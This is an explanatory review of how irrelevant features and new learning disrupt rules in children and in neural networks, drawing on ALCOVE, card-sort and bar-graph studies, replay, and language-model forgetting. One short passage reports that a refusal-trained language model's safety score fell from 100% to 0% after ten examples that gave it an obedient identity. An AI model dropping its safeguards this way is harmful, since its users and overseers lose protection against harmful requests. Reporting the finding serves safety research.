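In *Human Category Learning*, Kruschke (1993) compared ALCOVE and a standard backpropagation network with new data from people. The standard network did not attend to features selectively as people do, and it showed catastrophic forgetting when trained on new examples. ALCOVE had neither problem.

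Research from 1961 had shown that people learn categories more easily when fewer features matter. They also tend to learn more slowly when they have to combine two features, for instance when a toy is good if its size and brightness add up to more than some amount. A hidden unit in a standard network adds up weighted inputs, so it can combine two features as readily as it can use one. ALCOVE can only raise or lower attention to each feature separately, which gives it an advantage on rules that people also find easy.

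The protection against forgetting comes mostly from the separate units. A correction for a new toy mainly changes the association weights of units that respond to that toy. The overlap formula for a single unit also applies here, with the stored examples' activations in place of the features. If two stored toys activate each other's units at strength s, the share of a correction for one that carries over to the other is

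2s / (1 + s²)

For two toys that differ by 1 on a fully attended feature, s is 0.37 when c = 1, and 65% of the correction carries over. Raising c to 3 lowers s to 0.05 and the share to 10%.

But a high c also makes it harder to apply a rule to new cases. At c = 3, a hat with an α of 1 would reduce a match to 0.05, and the network would hardly recognise a striped toy wearing one. With an α of 0.1, the match would be 0.74. Selective attention lets the network keep its examples well separated on the features that matter and still apply the rule when an irrelevant feature changes.

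Kruschke points out that a standard network with adjustable attention on its inputs is still prone to catastrophic interference, even though it can behave much like one version of ALCOVE. The separate units in ALCOVE do not remove every risk either, because all the stored examples share one set of attention weights.

Models of this type also have trouble with new features. *Connectionist Modelling of Category Learning* identifies a shortcoming in how they handle items with different numbers of features. The hat example avoids this problem by treating the stored toys as having had a hat feature all along, with a value of 0 for "no hat".

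### Using one feature and remembering them all

Children often sort by several features at once, as one would expect if their attention is distributed, but they can also follow a one-feature rule while still taking in the other features. *The Role of Attention in Category Representation* (Gao, Turner and Sloutsky, 2024) summarises studies in which Deng and Sloutsky taught children and adults categories where one feature predicted the answer perfectly and several others predicted it only some of the time. Before training, the researchers pointed out which features mattered. Afterwards, they tested which features people used for sorting and which they remembered.

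Adults remembered the perfect feature much better than the others. Children aged four and five tended to remember all features equally well, even when they sorted by the perfect feature alone. A child who answers correctly may therefore still be processing the hats.

The less reliable features in these studies still carried some information, so attending to them was not a mistake in the way that attending to a random hat would be.

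*Directing Attention Shapes Learning in Adults but Not Children* reports two experiments on how attention affects learning. In one, 42 children aged seven to nine and 35 adults were told to attend to drawings of common objects. In the other, 53 children and 60 adults watched for repeats among shapes laid over the drawings, which made the drawings irrelevant to the task. Everyone then tried to identify the drawings from fragments as quickly as possible. Adults learned the drawings better when told to attend to them, but children learned them about equally well either way. When the drawings were irrelevant, children did better than adults in the first half of the test.

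Adults do not always filter out features. When Gao and colleagues taught adults a rule based on one feature, the adults sorted by that feature, remembered it best and seemed to suppress the others. When the training emphasised all the features, adults remembered them all well, and a model without filtering fitted their behaviour best.

Gao and colleagues tested two ways to add filtering to models such as ALCOVE, in which error correction mainly strengthens attention to useful features. One is a penalty that pushes small attention weights towards zero. The other makes features compete, so that when one gains attention, the rest lose it. This competition may explain how a redundant feature could weaken a rule. If hats start to match the correct answer, attention may shift to them from stripes, even though stripes still predict it.

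In *The Development of Selective Attention in Children's Emotion Reasoning*, Stein (2026) asked 180 children aged five to ten to sort an alien's emotional displays. Children could use a selective strategy, sorting by only the most predictive cue, or sort by all the cues together. Between the ages of five and about eight, use of the selective strategy rose by an average of 5 percentage points a year (95% interval 2 to 7 points). Older children were also more likely to stick to one strategy than to mix the two.

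### Focusing without filtering

Selective attention has two parts that can develop at different ages. Focusing strengthens the processing of a relevant feature, and filtering suppresses an irrelevant one. In ALCOVE, focusing raises the attention weight α for stripes, and filtering lowers it for hats. Both help a learner sort correctly, so researchers cannot tell them apart from accuracy alone.

Unger and Sloutsky (2021) designed two experiments for *Category Learning is Shaped by the Multifaceted Development of Selective Attention*. In the first, 33 four-year-olds, 35 five-year-olds and 53 adults learned to tell creatures called Zibbies from others called Tomas. Each creature had a flipper and a tail. The shape of one part always indicated which kind of creature it was, and the shape of the other was irrelevant. The researchers told participants that one part was important but didn't tell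 them which, so participants had to work it out from feedback over 32 trials.

In the second half of training, estimated accuracy was 62% for four-year-olds, 69% for five-year-olds and 96% for adults. A memory test then mixed familiar creatures with others that had a new flipper or tail. All three groups seemed to notice changes to the relevant part more readily, but the evidence was moderate, with about a 90% probability in each group that participants attended more to the relevant part.

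In the second experiment, the relevant and irrelevant parts swapped roles halfway through. Some participants had seen both parts from the start, while for the others, bubbles had covered the irrelevant part until the swap. Everyone then had to focus on a new part, but only those who had already seen it could have learned to filter it out. If they had, they should find the new rule harder to learn.

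| Age group | Participants, part visible / hidden | Probability that the hidden group learned the new rule better |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year-olds | 32 / 34 | 61% |
| Five-year-olds | 32 / 30 | over 99% |
| Adults | 58 / 53 | over 99% |

Five-year-olds who had seen the irrelevant part all along scored 54% after the swap, not reliably better than guessing. Unger and Sloutsky conclude that four-year-olds focus but do not yet filter in this task, while five-year-olds do both.

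Another possible reason for the four-year-olds' result is that many of them had not learned which part mattered. In the first experiment, this age group had barely learned it after twice as much practice. A child who has not worked out that the tail is irrelevant has no reason to filter it out. The researchers excluded only children who got a quarter or fewer of the trials right just before the swap, so many who were guessing probably remained in the sample.

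The age at which filtering begins also seems to depend on the task. The creatures had only one irrelevant part, the same one on every trial. Unger and Sloutsky suggest that even immature attention may filter under these favourable conditions, and they predict that filtering will appear at a later age with more complex categories. *Rule-Based Category Learning in Children* describes earlier work in which children aged 8 to 12 kept using an irrelevant feature that adults inhibited.

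Poor filtering cannot explain all of children's broad attention. *Exploration, Distributed Attention, and Development of Category Learning* reports two experiments with 201 adults and children aged four to six, in which the researchers removed the competition from distracting features. The children identified the features they needed but kept sampling more information than the task required. Even those who sorted well did this, so failure to understand the task does not fully explain it. Children seem to have a general tendency to explore.

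The source of this tendency is less clear. Ohio State University's *Kids' brains are built for distraction sometimes that's a good thing* describes Sloutsky's view that it comes from immature working memory, which makes it hard to hold on to a plan and screen out distractions. Turner, Sloutsky and colleagues (2023) used computational modelling and attribute the difference between children and adults to both children's poorer working memory and their greater interest in the features themselves.

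### When a salient feature hides the rule

Children who can easily learn a rule by itself may be unable to learn it when a more noticeable feature varies alongside it. In *When children fail to learn new categories*, Thibaut showed children unfamiliar shapes with four legs. In one category, the legs stood in two pairs. In the other, three legs stood together and the fourth stood apart. Some shapes had broad, vertical legs, while others had thin legs with the last one pointing to the right.

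Some children learned a rule based on the shape of the legs, where their grouping was irrelevant, and others learned a rule based on the grouping, where shape was irrelevant. A third set of children learned the grouping rule from figures whose legs were all thin and vertical. The table shows how many children out of ten learned each rule.

| Rule | Four-year-olds | Six-year-olds | Eight-year-olds |
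|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of legs, grouping irrelevant | 10 | 9 | – |
| Grouping of legs, shape irrelevant | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Grouping of legs, shape constant | 8 | 10 | – |

Most of the younger children could not find the grouping rule when the shape of the legs varied, although most children of the same age could learn it when the shape was constant. Irrelevant variation in grouping did not have the same effect on the shape rule. As with networks, the harm depends on how salient the added feature is compared with the relevant one. Children who learned the grouping rule with legs of constant shape could apply it to new figures, so they had not just memorised the pictures.

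Each group had only ten children, so the exact success rates are uncertain, but the difference between zero and eight successes is hard to attribute to chance. However, the distracting feature was present from the start, so the children had not first learned a rule that they could then forget.

### Pictures in bar graphs

School materials often deliberately include irrelevant features to keep children interested. In *Extraneous Perceptual Information Interferes With Children's Acquisition of Mathematical Knowledge*, Kaminski and Sloutsky (2012) showed 16 teachers two kinds of bar graph, one with plain bars and one with colourful objects inside the bars. All 16 said they would use the kind with objects, and 14 thought it would teach more effectively.

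The rule for reading either kind of graph is to find the top of the bar and read across to the number on the vertical axis. Unlike the answers to the picture pairs, this rule also applies to graphs a child has never seen.

In the first experiment, 122 children from kindergarten to second grade watched an experimenter read a graph and then read other graphs without feedback. Half learned with plain bars and half with bars full of objects. The number of objects was a spurious feature on the first graphs, where a bar worth five contained five shoes and children could get the right answer by counting them.

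When the test graphs showed fewer objects than the axis indicated, 90% of kindergarteners and 72% of first graders who had learned with objects counted the objects. Among children who had learned with plain bars, three quarters of kindergarteners and all first and second graders read their plain test graphs correctly. Both groups then saw bars with stripes or dots, and many children who had learned with objects tried to count the stripes, the dots or the horizontal lines behind the bars.

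A second experiment showed that good scores can hide this failure. The number of objects now matched the value on the axis in all the early graphs, and kindergarteners scored 93% on graphs with objects and 95% on graphs with plain bars. But when striped and dotted bars appeared, only 45% of kindergarteners who had learned with objects read them correctly, compared with 91% of those who had learned with plain bars. For first graders the figures were 77% and 100%.

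### A learned rule with pictures added

The third experiment comes closest to a child learning a rule and then meeting irrelevant features. Forty-four kindergarteners (average age 6.3 years) learned to read bar graphs with either plain bars or bars full of objects. All then read six graphs in random order: two with plain bars, two with patterned bars and two with objects whose number did not match the axis.

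Among the children who had learned with plain bars, 96% read most plain graphs correctly, but only 77% did so when the bars contained pictures of objects. About 22% counted the objects instead. Nearly all the children used the rule on plain bars in the same test, so they had evidently learned it, but the pictures kept some of them from applying it.

The children who had learned with objects did worse. Only 64% read plain graphs correctly, and 77% counted objects when there were objects to count. Learning the rule without distractions therefore gave children some protection against later distractions.

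If the two groups were equal in size, the drop from 96% to 77% amounts to only four children. Kaminski and Sloutsky found that objects reduced correct reading across both groups together, but they did not report a separate test for the children who had learned with plain bars.

A fourth experiment, with 40 kindergarteners, gives further reason for caution. The procedure was almost the same, except that the number of objects in the lesson never matched the axis. Only 10% of children who had learned with plain bars counted objects in the final test, and the type of graph had no reliable effect on whether children read the graphs correctly.

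That experiment also showed that a conflict between counting and the teacher's answer can help children learn. Of those who had learned with objects, 25% failed to read plain bars, compared with 37% in the third experiment, where counting had worked throughout the lesson. Children may look for another method when they notice this conflict, which doesn't arise when a feature always matches the right answer.

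Objects in a graph also draw children's attention and prompt them to count, which six-year-olds have practised for years. Kaminski and Sloutsky acknowledge that the experiments cannot separate the effect of this habit from that of colourful pictures in general. A hat on a toy doesn't prompt a competing procedure, so it may distract children less.

When children have practised a skill well, irrelevant pictures may slow them down without making them less accurate. *Visualizations during arithmetic tasks hamper performance and increase cognitive load in 9-year-olds* reports that children took longer over arithmetic problems with an irrelevant picture than over problems with text alone, but got just as many right. Distraction can also fade with experience. *Distraction of attention by novel sounds in children declines fast* reports that unfamiliar noises strongly disrupted children's performance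 at first, but by the last block of the experiment the effect was about as small in children as in adults.

ALCOVE is one possible explanation for this fading. In the example with two stored toys, a hat weakens the correct output, which creates an error even if the final answer is right. Reducing attention to the hat reduces the error, so feedback on toys with random hats should teach the learner to ignore the hats. Kaminski and Sloutsky's children received no feedback on the graphs with objects, so they could not learn to ignore the objects in this way.

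### When broad attention helps

A feature that is irrelevant now may matter later, and a learner who has filtered it out can miss the change. Ohio State University's *Young kids avoid one learning trap that often snares adults* (2022) describes an experiment by Nathaniel Blanco, Brandon Turner and Sloutsky with 38 adults and 30 children aged four and five. Participants sorted creatures with seven features into Flurps and Jalets while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. One feature, such as the colour of the tail, always matched the creature's group. Most of the others matched it only some of the time, and one was identical in all the creatures.

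Adults soon looked almost exclusively at the feature that always worked, while children learned more slowly and kept looking at all the features. Halfway through, without warning, the researchers made the constant feature differ between the two kinds, so that it now determined the answer. Children noticed its importance sooner than adults, who were more likely to fall back on the features that had been partly useful before. The adults had learned to ignore the constant feature and kept ignoring it when it began to matter, which Sloutsky calls learned inattention.

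This seems to conflict with the finding that five-year-olds struggled after the flipper and tail swapped roles, but the number of features may explain the difference. Five-year-olds may be able to ignore one irrelevant part when a creature has few parts, but not when it has seven. The change was also easier to notice in Blanco's experiment, because the new feature had never varied before.

Learned inattention also causes other problems for adults. Weichart, Unger and colleagues note that people who have optimised their attention for sorting do poorly at recognising individual items and fail to use other features when the one they rely on stops being informative. *Spontaneous discovery of novel task solutions in children* argues that children's wider attention could help them find a better strategy, because some shortcuts depend on information that the current strategy ignores.

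The same openness could lead children to lose a rule they have already learned. A child who quickly notices that hats have begun to match the answer may start to sort by hats, whereas an adult who has learned to ignore hats will keep using the stripes. It is unknown whether this happens, because the new feature in Blanco's experiment was relevant and the children never returned to the original rule.

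### The missing direct test

A direct test would be an A–B–A experiment in which task A is a rule and task B uses items with additional irrelevant features. We know of no experiment with this full sequence, although a dedicated search of the literature might find one.

In Kaminski and Sloutsky's third experiment, children were taught a rule in a lesson without distractions and later saw graphs with irrelevant pictures. But they had no separate period of practice with the pictures, and the different graphs came in random order, so the experiment did not measure how well children read plain graphs before and after seeing the pictures. Some children must have read plain graphs after graphs with objects, and nearly all of them still used the rule on plain graphs. Briefly seeing the pictures evidently did not erase the rule, though longer practice with them might.

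Unger and Sloutsky included a second period of learning, but they changed the rule and did not test the first one again. Woodbury and colleagues retested the original material, but the children had learned where cards were, not a rule they could apply to new cases.

A direct test could use the striped toys. All the children would first learn to sort them. Some would then practise with hats unrelated to the answer, others with hats that always matched it, and a control group would spend the same time on an unrelated activity. Finally, all the children would sort toys with and without hats, without feedback. Distraction alone should cause mistakes only on toys with hats. If practice had shifted attention away from the stripes or damaged the rule itself, the children who practised with hats should also make more mistakes than the control group on toys without hats.

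## Whether the old rule is erased or only out of reach

Even the direct test with striped toys could not show whether a lost rule was erased from memory or only hard to retrieve. Further tests can help distinguish the two.

| What happened to the rule | Relearning | A cue or a delay | Retest without the distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwritten | As slow as the first time | No recovery | No recovery |
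| Stored but not retrieved | Faster than the first time | May bring it back | No recovery |
| Known but not applied | Nothing to relearn | A hint about where to look may help | Immediate recovery |

A network with two weights shows why a rule can be out of reach and still leave savings. One weight, u, connects the stripe input to a hidden unit, and the other, v, connects that unit to the output. For a striped toy, the output is y = uv, and the correct output is 1. If later learning reduces v to 0 but leaves u at 1, the output is 0, the same as in an untrained network with u = 0.1 and v = 0.

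The two networks nevertheless learn at different speeds, because each training step changes v in proportion to u, and u in proportion to v. At a learning rate of 0.25, the output passes 0.5 after three steps in the trained network and after 13 in the untrained one. If later learning had also cut u to 0.1, the trained network would relearn no faster than the untrained one.

Fast relearning is evidence of a surviving trace only if the learner masters comparable new material more slowly. The arithmetic network started equally quickly on the "threes", which were new to it, so its quick start on relearning doesn't show that a trace survived.

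### Forgotten pairs that came back after two days

Darby and Sloutsky, of Ohio State University, added a break to their game with Pooh and Mickey to test whether children could recover pairs they seemed to have lost. In *Delayed remembering* (2015), 82 children aged four and five learned one set of pairs, then a second set that recombined the same objects. Half returned to the first set on the same day and the other half two days later. Guessing would give a score of 50%.

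| Game | Score at the start | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 60% | about 90% |
| Recombined set | about 60% | about 90% |
| First set again, same day | about 60% | about 90% |
| First set again, two days later | nearly 85% | just above 90% |

The children who returned on the same day seemed to be learning the first set from scratch, so by the savings test they had lost it. The other group had played the same two games but started 25 points higher after a break without practice. The first set must have left a trace in that group, and probably in the same-day group too, so a lack of savings does not prove that a memory is gone.

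The game taught the children the right answers as they played, so part of the lead may have come from faster relearning in the first few trials rather than from pairs they remembered at once.

The break removed the interference, but *When Delays Improve Memory* reports a second experiment in which children seemed to benefit only if they had received enough information to form complex memory structures. This fits the binding account. Time may strengthen a memory that links the turtle, the cap and Pooh, but it cannot create a link that the child had no way to form.

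Darby suggested that sleep might help, but comparing results from the same day with those from two days later cannot separate the effect of sleep from that of time. Time alone usually weakens young children's memory. *Neural correlates and reinstatement of recent and remote memory* reports that children aged five to seven lost more of what they had correctly learned than young adults did, over both short and long delays.

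### No such recovery for pairs seen once

Benear, Ngo and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding relational binding in early childhood*, tested overlap and delay together in 29 four-year-olds and 30 six-year-olds. The children watched animated tours of paired places, such as a red house and a blue house, with eight pairs of things in each. Half the pairs overlapped, so a bear, for example, appeared with a book in the red house and with a paint palette in the blue one. The other pairs had nothing in common. Each pair appeared once, for five seconds.

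The children took a test on two of the tours straight away. They then watched two more and took a test on those the next day at home. For each item, they chose its partner from four pictures, one of which came from the other house.

Both age groups remembered overlapping pairs less well than unique ones, and accuracy fell by about the same amount for both kinds of pair after the delay. The fall was large in a simple analysis (partial η² = 0.74), but it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for verbal intelligence (p = 0.07). The simple analysis is probably the better guide, because the same children took both tests and differences in intelligence between them cannot by themselves explain why the average fell.

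The children's mistakes gave one hint of protection against interference. After the delay, four-year-olds chose the picture from the wrong house more often than six-year-olds did on unique pairs, but not on overlapping pairs. Benear and colleagues suggest that the younger children's memory might best preserve the material most open to interference. The evidence is weak because it comes from one of four analyses and shows a difference between age groups, not an improvement over time.

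The two studies differ on whether a delay improves memory for overlapping material, but their methods also differed, so neither refutes the other. Darby and Sloutsky's children practised until they scored about 90%, and their break was twice as long as the one in Benear and colleagues' study. They also returned to an old set after learning a conflicting one, whereas Benear and colleagues did not test whether a later lesson had displaced an earlier one. A delay may help children to separate memories that are already strong and do little for weak ones. If so, a well-practised rule would be more likely to recover, but both studies taught arbitrary pairs rather than rules.

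It is also unclear how long the milder loss in the card-map experiment would have lasted, because Woodbury and colleagues tested the children's memory for the old cards soon after the children learned the new ones and did not test it later.

### Less interference without recovery in adults

Interference can disappear overnight even though no forgotten memory has returned. *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects* reports four experiments, each with 80 adults who studied two lists of word pairs. Some cues had a different answer in each list, such as "fruit" with "juice" in the first and "apple" in the second, while control pairs appeared in only one list.

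On an immediate test, the odds of recalling a first-list answer were half as high for changed pairs as for control pairs. A day later there was no reliable difference, but this was because recall had fallen overall and people had forgotten more of the control pairs. In the children's game, scores were much higher after the delay than on the same day, and only a rise like this shows that a memory has become easier to reach.

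One explanation for the adults' result, originally from the psychologist Alan Baddeley, is that memories fade quickly at first and then level off. Just after adults learn the second list, their memories of its answers are much stronger than their memories of the first list's answers and compete with them. A day later, both sets of memories are weak and the difference in strength is small.

Some old answers survived and were later given by mistake. When adults in another experiment tried to recall the second list, the odds of wrongly giving a first-list answer were about twice as high after a day as on an immediate test. These errors did not reliably reduce correct recall. *Retrieval Competition in Proactive Interference*, which measured the effect on correct recall, found that interference from the older list shrank after 24 hours. The change in an old memory's influence over time therefore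 depends partly on how that influence is measured.

In a further experiment, half the participants had to report during the second list whether a cue's answer had changed and, if so, recall the old answer. A day later, these participants remembered the old answers to changed cues better than answers in the control pairs, so the new list had helped them remember the old one. The exercise combined noticing the change with practice at recalling the old answer, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

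### When children know the rule but do not use it

A three-year-old may sort cards by the wrong rule moments after hearing the right one, and forgetting cannot explain this. In *Selective attention and attention switching*, Hanania and Smith review experiments that use the Dimensional Change Card Sort. A child sorts cards showing blue trucks and red stars into two trays, one marked with a red truck and the other with a blue star. Every card matches one tray in shape and the other in colour.

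The experimenter first asks the child to sort by shape, which nearly all children can do. The experimenter then says they will play the colour game and explains where each colour goes. Most four- and five-year-olds switch, but many three-year-olds go on sorting by shape.

Some changes to the task make it much easier. The table gives results for three-year-olds from several experiments that Hanania and Smith review. In the last two, both the old and new rules used shape, and the new rule was to put trucks with the star and stars with the truck.

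| Version of the task | Success after the switch |
|---|---|
| Standard | 42% of children |
| Standard, but the child names the relevant feature | 78% of children |
| Reversed shape rule, drawings without colour | 79% of children |
| Reversed shape rule, colours vary but do not matter | 29% of cards |

The percentages of children and of cards are not directly comparable, but the difference between the last two versions is large. Children had to learn the same reversal in both, and irrelevant variation in colour was enough to make most of their answers wrong, even though they never had to sort by colour. Here an irrelevant feature keeps children from using a new rule, whereas an A–B–A experiment would test whether it harms an old one.

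Children who fail usually sort all the cards by the old rule, which suggests strong attention to the old feature. Hanania and Smith propose instead that their attention is immature and only partly selective, since young children have trouble ignoring irrelevant features in many other tasks.

Garcia and Dick (2013), in *Stuck in the moment*, tested how long children keep sorting by the old rule. They gave the task to 62 bilingual children aged three to five, and 29 failed to switch. A week or a month later, they asked the children to sort the same cards by the second rule, which they repeated before every card. Of the children who had failed to switch, 9 of the 12 retested after a week failed again, as did 11 of the 17 retested after a month. All of the children answered questions about the rules correctly.

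The researchers' headline figure of 70% is for these 29 children, not the whole group. No child who had switched successfully the first time failed later. The study had no control group that first saw the cards at the second visit, but a child with no lingering memory of the first rule should have found the task as easy as any first round of sorting. Sorting by the first rule for a few minutes therefore seems to have still affected some children a month later.

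Helping children attend to the relevant feature can be enough for them to switch rules. In *Enhancing the executive functions of 3-year-olds*, Perone, Molitor and colleagues had 18 three-year-olds play a colour-matching game before the card task, while another 18 did only the card task. The game used none of the task's rules, but it made the children more likely to switch from shape to colour. The researchers had predicted this with a model in which earlier experience of colours strengthens attention to colour. In simulations, this experience raised the success rate from 30% to 81%. A similar game with shapes did not help other children switch from colour to shape, so the benefit depends on the feature.

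### Savings and probes in neural networks

Researchers can examine savings in networks over many tasks, which would take too long with young children. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, Davidson and Mozer (2019) trained an image network to answer ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contained a red object. They added one question at a time and kept training the network on the old ones until it scored 95% on all of them.

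Each new question disturbed the old ones, but the network needed less retraining every time. By the last few stages it hardly forgot the first question at all. To measure forgetting without this practice, Davidson and Mozer copied the network before each stage and trained the copy on the new question alone. They described its accuracy on an old question after t batches of training as

accuracy = 0.5 + 0.5 · α · exp(−βt)

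where 0.5 is the level of guessing, α is the strength of the memory at the start and β is the rate of forgetting. The more often the network had practised a question, the lower β was.

Part of the faster relearning may come from general experience, because the network also learned new questions faster as the series went on. But it learned the second question slowly, and doing so disrupted performance on the first question more than any later addition did. Experiments with only two tasks, which include most A–B–A studies, may therefore exaggerate how much networks forget over a longer series.

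Researchers can test more directly for surviving knowledge with a probe. They freeze the hidden layers, train a simple new readout on some examples of the old task, and test it on others. In the network with two weights, they would keep u fixed and train only v. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* cites several studies of what is called shallow forgetting, in which probes solved old tasks that the networks' own outputs no longer solved.

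A probe may succeed because the old features survived, or because it learned the task afresh from features that any network would have. Training the same kind of probe on a network that never learned the old task can help distinguish these explanations. Even if the old features survived, the network can't apply the old rule, because its original readout no longer turns those features into the right answer.

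### Language models that seem to forget facts

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, found a sudden loss that was almost entirely reversible. They trained a language model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and then taught it to answer questions about them, such as when they were born. Next they trained it to answer questions about 20,000 new people.

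Accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in the first 150 steps of training on the new people. To test whether the facts were still there, the researchers briefly retrained copies of the model from various points on half of the original questions. They tested the copies on the other half, so a copy could not score well by relearning the answers. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and copies from the end of training still scored 96%.

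A language model trained to refuse harmful requests showed a similar pattern. After training on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity, its safety score dropped from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten refusals then brought the score back to about 99%.

Zheng and colleagues distinguish a model's knowledge from its "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a task. They argue that the first training steps on the new people undid the alignment but left the facts mostly intact. Keeping the lowest layers fixed raised final accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%, while other methods reached at most 22%. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) adds that alignment usually affects only the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer, which would explain why it is easy to lose and to restore.

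Whether this forgetting was spurious depends on what the model was supposed to remember. It learned the facts from the biographies, and the first set of questions trained it to retrieve them. The facts survived, but the method of retrieving them is more like a rule, because it applied to every person in the biographies. Later training may have overwritten that method, and the brief retraining may have taught it again.

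### A loss that reverses without old examples

In October 2026, *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* showed that training on new facts alone can first hide old facts and then bring many of them back. The researchers trained a model on two groups of invented people. Answers about group A, such as home towns and employers, came from one half of a list, and answers about group B came from the other half. They then trained the model on new people whose answers came from B's half. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered even though this training included nobody from A, and then slowly declined.

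An example with made-up scores shows how training could hide facts without erasing them. Suppose a model scores Boston 5, Denver 3 and Lima 1 as someone's home town, and answers with the highest-scoring city. The new people all come from cities in Lima's half of the list, so training adds 6 to every city in that half. Lima now scores 7, and the model answers "Lima". But Boston still ranks above Denver, and removing the extra 6 points makes Boston the answer again, which is correct.

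The shift affects all the old facts because the questions have similar wording and so produce similar activity inside the model. Training moves the shared part of this activity towards the new answers. Normalization then rescales the model's hidden activity to a fixed size, so as the common shift grows, the activity that identifies each person becomes a smaller share of the total.

In a simplified model, the shift grows while the following quantity is positive and shrinks once it is negative:

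σγ_shared − sγ_individual

Here s is the size of the shift and σ is the size of the activity specific to each person. The two γ terms measure how much each kind of activity favours the correct answers for the new people. Early in training, the person-specific activity favours wrong answers, so γ_individual is negative and the shift grows. Once the model has learned the new people individually, γ_individual becomes positive. The shift now interferes with the new answers too, so training reverses it.

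When the researchers subtracted the shared part of the change in scores, group A's collapse disappeared. Only the slow decline remained, caused by changes to individual facts that accumulate and do not reverse. The model's memories were therefore partly hidden and partly eroded over time.

The same researchers then trained OLMo 2 1B, a small language model that had already learned from ordinary text, on new facts. When these were random details about invented people, the model's recall of old facts collapsed, recovered and then eroded, as before. Recall did not recover when the new facts were the makers of real products. But removing a single direction from the change to each set of weights restored recall of most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size made no difference.

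The proposed reason is that a type of product gives a clue to its maker, as a car model does to the carmaker. The common shift would therefore remain useful for the new facts, and training would not tend to undo it. If so, new material with a pattern of its own may keep old knowledge hidden for longer than arbitrary material does. But the two kinds of new facts also differed in other ways, and the researchers tested only one ordinary language model.

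### An irrelevant sentence in a maths problem

A language model can also get a problem wrong without having forgotten anything. Its weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so adding a distracting sentence to a question changes only the model's temporary activity. If the user retests the model without that sentence, the same weights process the original question exactly as before.

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) uses a problem in which a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 dollars a day. If the problem also mentioned that five of the eggs were small, a distracted model might subtract those as well and answer 8.

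In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that irrelevant clauses of this kind lowered the accuracy of language models by up to 65%. They concluded that the models matched familiar patterns instead of reasoning. Qu and Gomes looked inside one model, Llama-3.3-70B, to find where the error arises.

Researchers compared problems containing a misleading clause with versions containing a harmless clause with the same numbers. At each of the model's 80 layers in turn, they copied the internal activity for the harmless version into the misleading one. Copying at any layer up to the 22nd gave the model the full benefit of the harmless version, but copying at layer 36 gave only 10% of it. Other tests indicated that the model chooses its arithmetic operations between these layers and fills in the numbers at about layer 40. The misleading clause had therefore led the model to choose the wrong operations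 before it did any calculation.

The researchers then doubled the output of 134 of the model's attention heads, components that pass information from one part of a text to another. These heads tended to counteract the misleading step. Without any retraining, the model solved 51% of the problems it had previously got wrong. It solved 19% when the researchers instead doubled the output of a similar number of random heads from other layers, so the choice of heads accounted for about 32 percentage points of the improvement. The model's weights evidently still contained what it needed for many of these problems.

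The heads are not simply helpful or harmful. Doubling those that favoured the misleading step also led the model to solve 33% of the problems it had failed, and switching them off ruined its performance on ordinary problems.

Models that write out long chains of reasoning are less affected by irrelevant information. *DAGGER* (2026) tested models on maths problems in Bangla with such information added. The score of one small model without special training in reasoning fell from 53.7% to 13.0%. Reasoning models lost 14 to 20 percentage points and produced about five times as much text. Quantities belonging to another person or thing in the story caused the most errors.

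Larger models were also affected. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 fell by about 20% when the problems contained two distractors. All of these models are older or much smaller than the strongest models of late 2026, so the results do not show how much an irrelevant sentence still affects those.

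## Reducing forgetting by revisiting and ordering the material

A language model distracted by an extra sentence in its prompt recovers as soon as the user removes that sentence, but a network whose weights have changed needs more training on the old task. Replay, also called rehearsal, provides this training while the network is still learning the new task. Van de Ven and colleagues describe replay as perhaps the most widely used approach to continual learning.

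### How replay works

While the network trains on task A, the program copies some of the examples and their correct answers into a store of limited size, known as a memory buffer. At each step of training on task B, it takes one batch of new examples and another batch from the buffer, and changes the weights to reduce the error on both. *Reliable Replay through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning* (2026) gives the standard quantity to minimise as

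L_new + (λ/m) · Σ ℓ(zᵢ)

where L_new is the error on the new batch, ℓ(zᵢ) is the error on stored example i, m is the number of stored examples, and λ sets how much the old material counts. Lesort, for instance, stored 100 randomly chosen images per class and sampled them so that every class appeared equally often.

Replay requires extra storage and computing time. If a fraction ρ of the training steps uses old material and the network still needs the same amount of new training, the total number of steps is multiplied by 1/(1 − ρ). Using a fifth of the steps for old material makes training 25% longer, and using half of them doubles it.

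Replaying a small share of the old items is often enough, because learning something usually takes more training than keeping it. Van de Ven and colleagues also mention a suggestion from cognitive science that a learner may need to replay only the old items that resemble the new ones. The overlap formula supports this, since learning a new item cannot change the answer to an old item that shares nothing with it.

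### Replay in the two-feature network

Weight decay and bright paint had moved the toy network's weights from (1, 0) to (0.2, 0.4), where it sorted striped toys with blue feet wrongly. Replaying unpainted toys from the first batch alongside the painted ones reverses this. Fitting the painted toys requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, which many pairs of weights satisfy. Fitting the unpainted toys requires w₁ = 1 but allows any w₂, so only (1, 0) fits both.

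The table shows the network as it alternates one step on an unpainted toy with one on a painted toy, at a learning rate of 0.25 and without further decay. The correct output for both test toys is 1.

| Pairs of steps | Weights | Striped toy, unpainted feet | Striped toy, blue feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.20, 0.40) | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 1 | (0.35, 0.30) | 0.35 | −0.25 |
| 3 | (0.59, 0.19) | 0.59 | 0.20 |
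| 10 | (0.92, 0.04) | 0.92 | 0.84 |

If weight decay continues at 0.1% per step, the weights settle very close to (1, 0) instead of exactly on it.

The network must train on both painted and unpainted toys to learn that the paint adds nothing. Training on the unpainted toys alone would bring w₁ back to 1 but leave w₂ at 0.4, because toys without paint cannot change the paint's weight.

### When replay fails

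If the stored toys also have matching paint, they impose the same condition as the new ones. The network at (0.2, 0.4) then makes no error on either batch, so replay changes nothing. Replay failed for the same reason in Busch and colleagues' experiment with spheres and cubes.

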